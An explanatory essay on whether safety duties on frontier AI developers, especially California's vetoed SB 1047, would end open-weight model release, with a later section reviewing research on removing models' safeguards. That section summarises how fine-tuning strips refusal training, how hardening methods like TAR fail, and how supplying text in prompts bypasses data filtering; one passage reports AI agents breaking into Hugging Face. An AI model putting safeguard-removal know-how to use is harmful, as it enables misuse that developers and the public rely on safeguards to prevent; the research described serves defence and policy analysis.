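# Whether legal duties on frontier AI developers would end open-weight model release

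## What publishing a model's weights gives up, and what frontier laws ask

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the leading American companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do so regularly, and OpenAI and Amazon have each done so at least once. Opponents of the laws argue that a publisher cannot control what others do with modified copies, so a legal duty to prevent misuse is in effect a ban on publishing.

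Some people claim that legal duties on frontier AI developers would end all open-weight release, others that they would end it only for the most capable models, and others only that the legal risk would deter some developers. Which claim holds depends on what a law requires and whether a developer can still comply after publishing the weights.

### Weights, fine-tuning and two ways to release a model

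A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

Anyone with the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A university can fine-tune a model on a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also make the model answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse.

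A developer that serves a model through an interface keeps the weights. Users send text to the developer's computers and get an answer back. A developer that publishes the model puts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for such files, where anyone may copy them. The result is usually called an open-weight model. "Open source" is also common, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that this term overstates the openness, since many of these releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter less to a legislator, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

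Very few open-weight models are near the frontier. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and Özcan and colleagues note that even among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times the size of others. A frontier law applies only to models above a threshold of training effort or capability, so a rule that stopped every covered release would still not affect most models on Hugging Face.

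### The controls that end at publication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer of a closed model can address misuse by detecting and disrupting it, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, deciding who gets access, and withdrawing the model. The developer permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights.

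These safeguards all work because the developer's computers stand between the user and the model. A company that serves a model can check customers' identities and close the account of anyone who asks for help with an attack. It can run classifiers, small programs that screen requests and answers, and keep records that show a pattern of abuse across many conversations. When someone finds a way around a safeguard, the company can fix it on its servers for every user at once. If the model's weights are published, the developer can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, since the old copies keep working.

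In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examined which of an existing set of safety procedures fail once a model's weights are public. For models of intermediate risk, the procedures had relied on identity checks, content restrictions at the interface, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model, none of which work after publication. The framework has some authority because Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own leading models, co-wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation.

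The contrast with closed models is less sharp in practice. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, and Tse and colleagues note that this too can override its safety training. A provider also sees little of what its customers build. A publisher of open weights, meanwhile, keeps a few weak ways to control how its model is used. It can look for altered versions on public sites, embed a hidden signature that helps to trace copies (although modifying the model may damage it), or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military users allegedly worked with Meta's models anyway.

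A developer can still build safeguards into the weights before publishing them. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests, though others can often undo the refusals. The developer gives up control over access, but a firm that downloads the weights and sells access to them can choose to screen its own customers.

### What is at stake on either side

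Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they need its weights, which an interface does not provide. AISI does some of its safety research on open models for this reason. A hospital or a ministry can run a downloaded model on its own premises, so that no data goes back to the provider and the provider cannot change or retire the model. Openness also lowers the cost of entry for firms and countries that could never afford a frontier training run.

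Price is part of the competitive case. AISI gave models a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure use) to attack a simulated network. At list prices, which an attacker would also pay, one such run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Defenders of open release reply that victims of attacks can use the models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right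 about different defenders. A technology company with its own security staff gains from a model it can adapt overnight, but an organisation without such staff may not.

Despite these benefits, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or see how people use them. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, lists work on Firefox that illustrates the misuse at issue. In October 2026, the institute's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed provider that noticed a customer doing this for gain could cut the customer off.

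Running and altering the largest models takes expensive hardware and some skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered copy, which people without that skill can then download. Harm can also be accidental, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training.

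The harm done by open weights is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse, and warned against reading this as proof of safety. A publisher also cannot count misuse that it cannot see, so a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for a published model than for one offered only as a service.

### How far open models trail the frontier

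Open-weight models trail the best models by months rather than years, so duties on frontier models could affect them too. Epoch AI put the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was no better, within statistical error. The allowance for error was generous, since an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When its central estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 had been three months.

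Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed companies do not always release their best models. The weaker private results are perhaps due to open developers tuning harder for the public tests. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosts whose versions may perform worse than the original.

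AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It limits the new result to cyber and does not claim that open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

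More recent figures do not show the gap closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That estimate uses Epoch's own cyber index, so it does not directly extend AISI's series. On general capability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so the lag has risen and fallen without an obvious direction.

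The gap can look smaller when measured in months than in points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on another index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. According to the article, tighter export controls and measures against copying from closed models could extend the Chinese lag to nine months, though this is conjecture for now.

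An open model can trail closed models by only a short time and still fall outside a given law. Several laws set their thresholds by training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and open models have reached high scores with much less of it. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scores about 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and xAI's closed Grok 4 scores about 147 with 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch marks the Grok compute figure as speculative. If it is roughly right, a compute threshold between the two would cover Grok 4 but not an open model of the same ability.

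### Six kinds of duty

Frontier laws and bills differ a good deal in wording, but their requirements for developers fall into six kinds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined several of them, which is one reason people arguing about "the duties" so often have different duties in mind.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Does it assume control after release? |
|---|---|---|
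| Publish a safety plan | State how it assesses and limits severe risks, and follow the statement | No, unless the plan promises later controls |
| Test before release | Measure dangerous capabilities before outsiders get the model | No |
| Install safeguards | Stop the model from helping with serious harm | Yes for safeguards around the model; no for those inside it, which others can alter |
| Do not release if the risk is unreasonable | Hold back a model whose risk exceeds the legal limit | No, but the loss of control raises the risk |
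| Monitor, report and shut down | Watch how people use the model, notify authorities of incidents, switch it off if necessary | Yes, except for reporting incidents the developer hears about |
| Pay for harm | Pay compensation or penalties when the model contributes to harm | No, but liability can outlast control |

A developer that publishes weights can write a safety plan and run tests as well as anyone else, but its tests have to cover more. A closed developer can test the product as it will run, with its filters on, whereas Tse and colleagues want a publisher to measure the most a capable outsider could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them.

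The clearest example of a duty that developers cannot meet after open release is monitoring and being able to shut down every copy of a model. They can still comply if the law covers only the copies they run themselves. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models and steers their developers towards pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

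The ban on unreasonably risky releases doesn't require developers to control a model after release, but it is still harder to meet for those who publish weights. A closed developer can bring a worrying model under the limit with account checks and filters, then sell access to it. A publisher has to judge the same model without those safeguards and account for how strangers may modify it. Tse and colleagues conclude that voluntary thresholds should therefore treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A statute with a single standard for both would probably have the same effect, even if it didn't mention open weights.

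A law that makes developers liable for harm still lets them publish a model's weights. How much it deters them from publishing depends on whether they are liable for any harm the model contributes to, or only when they failed to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person would take in their position. Under either rule, a developer that has kept the weights private can limit its liability by withdrawing the model when it learns of a danger, but one that has published them may be liable for harm from copies it can neither fix nor recall.

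## The argument that the duties amount to a ban

The claim that safety duties would end open-weight release developed in California in 2024. That February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the companies that train the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes such as a mass-casualty weapon or a devastating cyberattack. In July, Wiener told a sceptical audience of start-up founders, "My goal is not to shut down open source," as the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. His critics replied that the bill would do so anyway, at least for the largest models, and cited a few of its clauses.

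### What the early drafts required

The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Wiener meant to set the threshold above every existing model. He put the largest ones at about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 2 April.

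Most of the duties depended on whether a covered model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that somebody could use it to cause any of four kinds of harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of comparable severity.

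A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it, and the bill defined modification to include removing safeguards. So a model that refused every question about nerve agents still had a hazardous capability if experts could remove the refusals and get answers that would help someone make a weapon. The rule was the same for closed and open models, but it was a greater burden on developers who publish their weights, because they have to expect that some strangers will do what the experts did.

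Developers had two routes to releasing a covered model. One was a "positive safety determination", for which the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications. If it could not make the determination before training, it tested the trained model and considered the question again. A shortcut applied to any model less capable than an existing one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury if it did so before training.

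The June 2024 text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made clear that seeking one was optional. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, a standard that did not require full or practical certainty. The text also extended the penalty of perjury to all the certificates.

The other route was for developers that could not rule out a hazardous capability. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce overlooked this route when it complained that developers would have to rule out such a capability before training a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule one out. The committee expected most developers to find that they could not, and the bill let those developers train the model if they took precautions.

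These precautions worried open developers most. Before release, the developer had to put in place "reasonable safeguards" to prevent anyone from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause one of the listed harms. It also had to prevent people from using the model to make such a derivative. If an unreasonable risk of either kind of misuse remained, it could not release the model. A derivative was any copy of the model, modified or not, or any combination of the model with other software. Under the April text, the original developer remained responsible for a model no matter how much someone else retrained it, but the June text set a limit.

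A developer on this route also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The April text did not specify whether that person was the developer or anybody with a copy. A publisher could meet the narrower duty by switching off its own machines, but no publisher could ever meet the broader one. Critics read the clause broadly, and so did the committee's analysis, which described the duty as a "kill switch" for all copies on all computers and left out the words about custody. The Legislature narrowed the clause in June.

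Only the state's Attorney General could sue. A court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. It could also award damages to victims. It could order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat.

### From the first hearing to the veto

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. As it moved to the Assembly, Wiener dropped the test of similar performance and limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Later amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury, replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board, and required developers to take "reasonable care" where earlier drafts had required reasonable assurance (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). The Assembly passed the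 bill on 28 August by 41 votes to 9 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. According to Kohler, they predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than harmful uses, would hold back innovation. Google and OpenAI sold access to their best models without releasing the weights, so concern about open release is very unlikely to have been their main motive. Meta, by contrast, published the weights of its Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that doing so kept power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Anthropic, which also kept its weights private, gave the bill measured support after the Legislature adopted some of the company's suggestions.

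Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He pointed out in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He still acknowledged "real threats posed by the technology", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

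Neither objection concerns open weights. The complaint about large models would, if anything, justify covering more of the smaller models that open developers publish. The veto ended the bill but left unresolved whether its critics were right about open release.

### Five steps from a duty to a ban

The critics stressed different parts of the bill, but their versions fit together into one argument:

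1. The duty to prevent serious harm extends to modified copies of the model.
2. No safeguard survives modification by someone who holds the weights.
3. The developer can neither see nor stop what other people do with their copies.
4. The developer's liability for those copies is open-ended.
5. Therefore the only safe way to comply is not to publish.

Lee makes most of this argument in his article. Meta had trained its Llama models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, he wrote, but it probably could not stop someone from downloading one and fine-tuning the refusals away. Yet the bill might require Meta to certify that modified versions, as well as the originals, posed no unreasonable risk. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the same clauses would hold the original developer liable for misuse downstream. "The natural response from developers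 will be to stop releasing open-source models," she wrote, as quoted in Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*.

The argument was correct about the text, since both the April and June versions explicitly applied the safeguard duty to derivatives. But a legislature can draft the duty differently, either by limiting it to the model as its developer published it or by transferring responsibility to the modifier at some point. The argument's premise would then no longer hold.

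Whether safeguards survive modification is an empirical question that the wording of a statute cannot settle. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), who helped develop the usual method of training and fine-tuning language models, gave the example of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B and a version that other people had fine-tuned. The original model's answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, while the fine-tuned version's answers described it as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. The fine-tuning took about 0.03 per cent of the time spent training the original, far below the 25 per cent at which the June text shifted responsibility to the modifier.

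The example shows that fine-tuning can cheaply change what a model will say, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can cheaply change what a model can do. A model trained on many texts about Taiwan needs little further training to describe it differently, but a model whose developer removed the relevant biology from its training data might need a good deal more before it could help with a pathogen. Howard claimed more broadly that these models are general-purpose tools that anyone can adapt to any end at little cost. If that is true of adding dangerous knowledge as well as removing refusals, no safeguard built into the weights will be enough.

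Nobody disputes that a publisher cannot track its model after release, but how much this matters again depends on the law's wording, as the two readings of the shutdown duty show. The April text also required developers to ensure that harms could be traced to the model and the user responsible, but only "to the extent reasonably possible", so a publisher with no records of use could still comply.

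Critics used their strongest language about liability. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that open developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Chamber of Progress quotes him in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page against the bill. The page also reproduces an example by Dean Ball, then at George Mason University. An attacker with poor English writes his own malicious code and asks a model only for a polished email, which he uses to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball thought prosecutors might investigate the model's developer for perjury, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

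Ball's example is less troubling under the April definitions, which required that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The attacker could have got his email from any small model or a friend who could write. Askonas had a better case. The text set no date after which a publisher stopped being responsible for modified copies, and it capped fines but not damages. However, a developer was liable only if it had violated the bill's duties, not merely because someone had used its model to do harm.

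The machine-learning pioneer Andrew Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, made a different argument about liability that does not depend on modified copies. The bill required developers to state, under penalty of perjury, what serious harms their model might cause, although leading researchers did not know. A developer might take precautions it honestly believed were reasonable, and a prosecutor might persuade a jury years later that they were not. Ng expected that some developers would hire lawyers and that "others will simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". Legislators dealt with part of this problem by removing the criminal penalties. The uncertainty about future juries is harder to remove, because it comes with any standard based on reasonableness.

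Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about the safe way to comply, and it depends on how companies behave. Lee wrote that if some readings of a law carry millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer will advise the client to act as if those readings were correct. For Meta, that would mean publishing nothing above the threshold. A bolder company, or one with less to lose, might have published under the same clauses.

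The bill's text did not clearly forbid open-weight release. It required "reasonable safeguards", and the publisher of a covered model with a hazardous capability could argue that it had installed the best ones available, even if anyone could remove them. But the publisher would still have had to show that no unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, and removable safeguards do little to reduce that risk. A court could hardly have approved the release without deciding how likely misuse was, or whether the model's benefits counted in its favour, a question the drafts did not settle.

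### The reply that some models should stay closed

Some supporters of the bill accepted nearly all of this argument but didn't consider it an objection. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Lee. On this view, if a model can help a stranger kill thousands of people, and the developer can do nothing before release to prevent this, then the developer can't comply because the model is too dangerous. Exempting such models because they are open would exempt the ones that are hardest to control.

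Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, took a similar view. Kohler reports he called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and warned that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm, which terms of service cannot fix. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, as saying the bill took "a very sensible approach". Anthropic thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

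Lee granted that the reply works if the models could threaten humanity's survival. He noted that Dan Hendrycks, who headed the group Lee considered the bill's most important co-sponsor, put the chance of such a threat at 80 per cent. Lee found the reply unconvincing for lesser dangers, because a manufacturer that had to certify that none of its trucks would ever carry a bomb might have to stop making trucks. He thought it very plausible that people would use future models for cyberattacks, one of which might cause more than $500 million of damage. But the same models would probably help defenders find flaws in their own systems, and might do more good than harm. He could not tell whether the bill would let a developer cite those benefits as a defence in court.

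Lee and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are. Howard disagrees with the bill's supporters about the burden of proof. He argued that a general-purpose tool is neither safe nor unsafe, so if developers must show that a model is safe before release, "they can't be released at all". Nobody could certify a pen or a printing press as safe by that standard. But the bill only required developers to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a short list of catastrophes that would be much harder to cause without the model, not to prove that the model was harmless. Most tools easily pass that test, and in 2024 most language models probably did too.

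Mowshowitz's reply works much better for a model known to be dangerous than for one whose test results are inconclusive. A developer that withholds an inconclusively tested model gives up the benefits of release for certain, to avoid a harm that may never have been possible. Federal officials leaned toward allowing release at the time. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government not to restrict open weights immediately, as Reason noted.

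Howard proposed regulating deployment, meaning running a model as part of a working product, but not the publication of weights. The operator of a product can test it as a whole, filter its inputs and outputs, and put a person in charge. This approach would suit harms caused by companies that run AI products openly, but it does little about an attacker who downloads the weights, runs them in private, and already intends to break a more serious law than a deployment rule.

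### How few open models came near the threshold

Wiener defended the bill in an open letter, which Howard quotes, saying that almost all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements at all". Even Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta published it in July 2024, had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than half the threshold. The bill also placed no duties on anyone who fine-tuned a published model for a modest sum.

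Lee accepted this but argued that models were growing fast and that Meta's next generation might well cross the threshold. Whether later open models would have been covered depends largely on which draft became law. Under the April text, a model that performed like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 could be covered even if it had been trained with less compute, so each gain in efficiency would have brought in more models. Under the June text, only the amount of compute and its cost mattered. The April text would probably have covered Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI rates about level with Grok 4 despite far less training compute, but the June text would not have.

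The June threshold therefore eases the fear of a ban but does little to address the fear of catastrophe. Lee himself wondered whether it had made the bill ineffective, since a company that learned to build powerful models for less than $100 million would never need to comply.

### Three claims that share one word

People who called SB 1047 a ban on open models meant at least three different things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

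The broadest claim is that the bill would have ended open-weight release altogether. The magazine Reason came close to this when it called the bill a "death knell to open-source AI development". The bill would not have done this directly, because it placed no duties on developers for models below the threshold. The claim could be true only indirectly, because many start-ups and universities build on large models published by others and would suffer if developers stopped publishing them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford added that people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. This second worry is weaker on the narrow reading of the shutdown duty, under which the developer could not shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The first worry remains, but smaller open models would still have been available.

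A narrower claim is that the bill would have banned the most capable open models. Howard made this claim, but with an easily missed qualification. He thought the bill's definition of an AI model might exclude the raw models that developers release, in which case the bill would cover almost nothing. He expected it to "block all open source frontier models" only if the Legislature or the courts closed that gap. Even then, a developer could have released a large model that stayed harmless after determined fine-tuning. The claim is therefore strongest for models that are above the threshold and dangerous once modified, and banning those is hard to distinguish from what the bill's supporters wanted. For large models in general, the claim holds only if no developer could ever rule out a hazardous capability.

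The most modest claim is that the bill would have deterred some developers from publishing, whether or not it forbade them to. Lee, Ng and Lofgren all argued this, though Lofgren and Ng sometimes used stronger words. This claim needs much less support than the other two, because it holds if a company's lawyers cannot rule out a safeguard failing or a court adopting the harshest reading, and the company stands to lose more from publishing than it gains. Researchers from the University of California and more than 20 other institutions feared a still milder effect, in which developers would keep releasing models but under restrictive licences.

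The deterrence claim is also the hardest to confirm or refute from the bill's text, because it depends on what developers would have done. Lee expected the market to split into strong closed models above the threshold and much weaker open models below it. SB 1047 was vetoed, so nobody could observe whether it would have caused that split.

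## Whether safeguards survive modification

Critics of SB 1047 assumed that no safeguard survives once other people hold a model's weights. Later experiments largely support this assumption for safeguards that rely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Models that never learned the dangerous material have withstood far more tampering, though researchers have shown this mainly for small models and for biology.

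Anyone who runs a published model can leave out the filters around it. Tse and colleagues still see some value in releasing the filters with the weights, to prevent accidents and deter unskilled users. But any safeguard meant to stop a determined attacker has to be in the weights.

### How easily refusals come off

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it after the main training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A little more training can make those abilities available again.

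*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals offer little resistance to tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. The team counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost those abilities is of little use to an attacker. Each model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it.

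Larger models did no better. In a preliminary trial, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under the same kind of attack. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards also increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

Careless tampering can badly damage a model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. But for every model, an automated search through different settings found at least one attack that avoided such damage.

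Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, but less than malicious fine-tuning does. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and the main concern is highly motivated attackers. But unskilled users can download copies that others have altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

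### Hardening a model after training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., August 2024) proposed a method called TAR, which simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that tampering achieves less. The researchers reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried, and they hoped such work would let open release continue in line with regulation. One of them was Dan Hendrycks, whose group co-sponsored SB 1047. If the result had lasted, a publisher could have cited TAR as a safeguard that also covered modified copies.

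That December, Qi and colleagues re-evaluated TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. O'Brien and colleagues report that this paper and a later study found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Hossain and colleagues reached much the same view when they tested a Llama model that TAR's inventors had hardened themselves. Its worst harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. But even before any attack, it got only about 18 per cent of the general test right, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version, and few developers would accept such a loss for so little protection. Failure to follow the answer format explained 8 percentage points of the loss, and wrong answers explained the rest.

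TAR's history is fairly typical. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack, the best defences last only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. Because a batch can hold many examples, the gap is smaller than it looks, but Casper and colleagues still consider it a serious problem for the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the estimate of several hundred steps.

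One reason for the gap is that researchers tend to harden a model against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose another. The strength of the attack also matters. Hossain and colleagues found that a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any model below 0.82. A company that lets customers fine-tune on its own servers can limit them to weak attacks, but one that publishes the weights cannot.

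Attempts to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, known as "unlearning", have also worked poorly. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to hide the knowledge without removing it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to stop the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They removed from its training data any text about dual-use biology, which could help with both medicine and weapons.

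The team searched every document for terms on a list drawn from about 24,000 texts on the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further attention, and the rest were flagged. In the stricter version of the experiment, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the models.

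The researchers then trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in the filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on a public set of questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer to the original questions gave a score of 46 per cent, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

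The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

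Like TAR's early results, the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the developers' own attacks, and the team accepts that other attacks might work better. Its comparison with rival defences is sounder, because it attacked those in the same way. The team also published the models, so others can test the claim.

Ten thousand steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used roughly 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, warn that a safeguard that resists thousands of steps of training may still cost only tens of dollars to overcome.

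O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text to train on. The benchmark they used and its accompanying collections of text cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. This could be an obstacle for a lone attacker, though probably not for a government. Nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

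### When the user supplies what is missing

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attacker who supplied the abstract and also fine-tuned the model could get past every combination of defences the team tried.

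The researchers argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with access to the right paper could read it without help. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model finds dozens of papers, compares their methods and works out why an experiment failed. However, a model without knowledge of virology may, like a novice, be bad at finding the right papers. Casper and colleagues think this is plausible but know of no test of it in large models.

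Filtering has also had mixed results outside this experiment. Casper and colleagues report that one version was ineffective on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI fine-tuned for harmful use before release to see how dangerous they could become. The researchers suspect that the results depend heavily on how a developer filters the data, but developers often don't document how much they removed.

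It is also unclear how well filtering would work for frontier models. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless ones. A developer might not discover that filtering had failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

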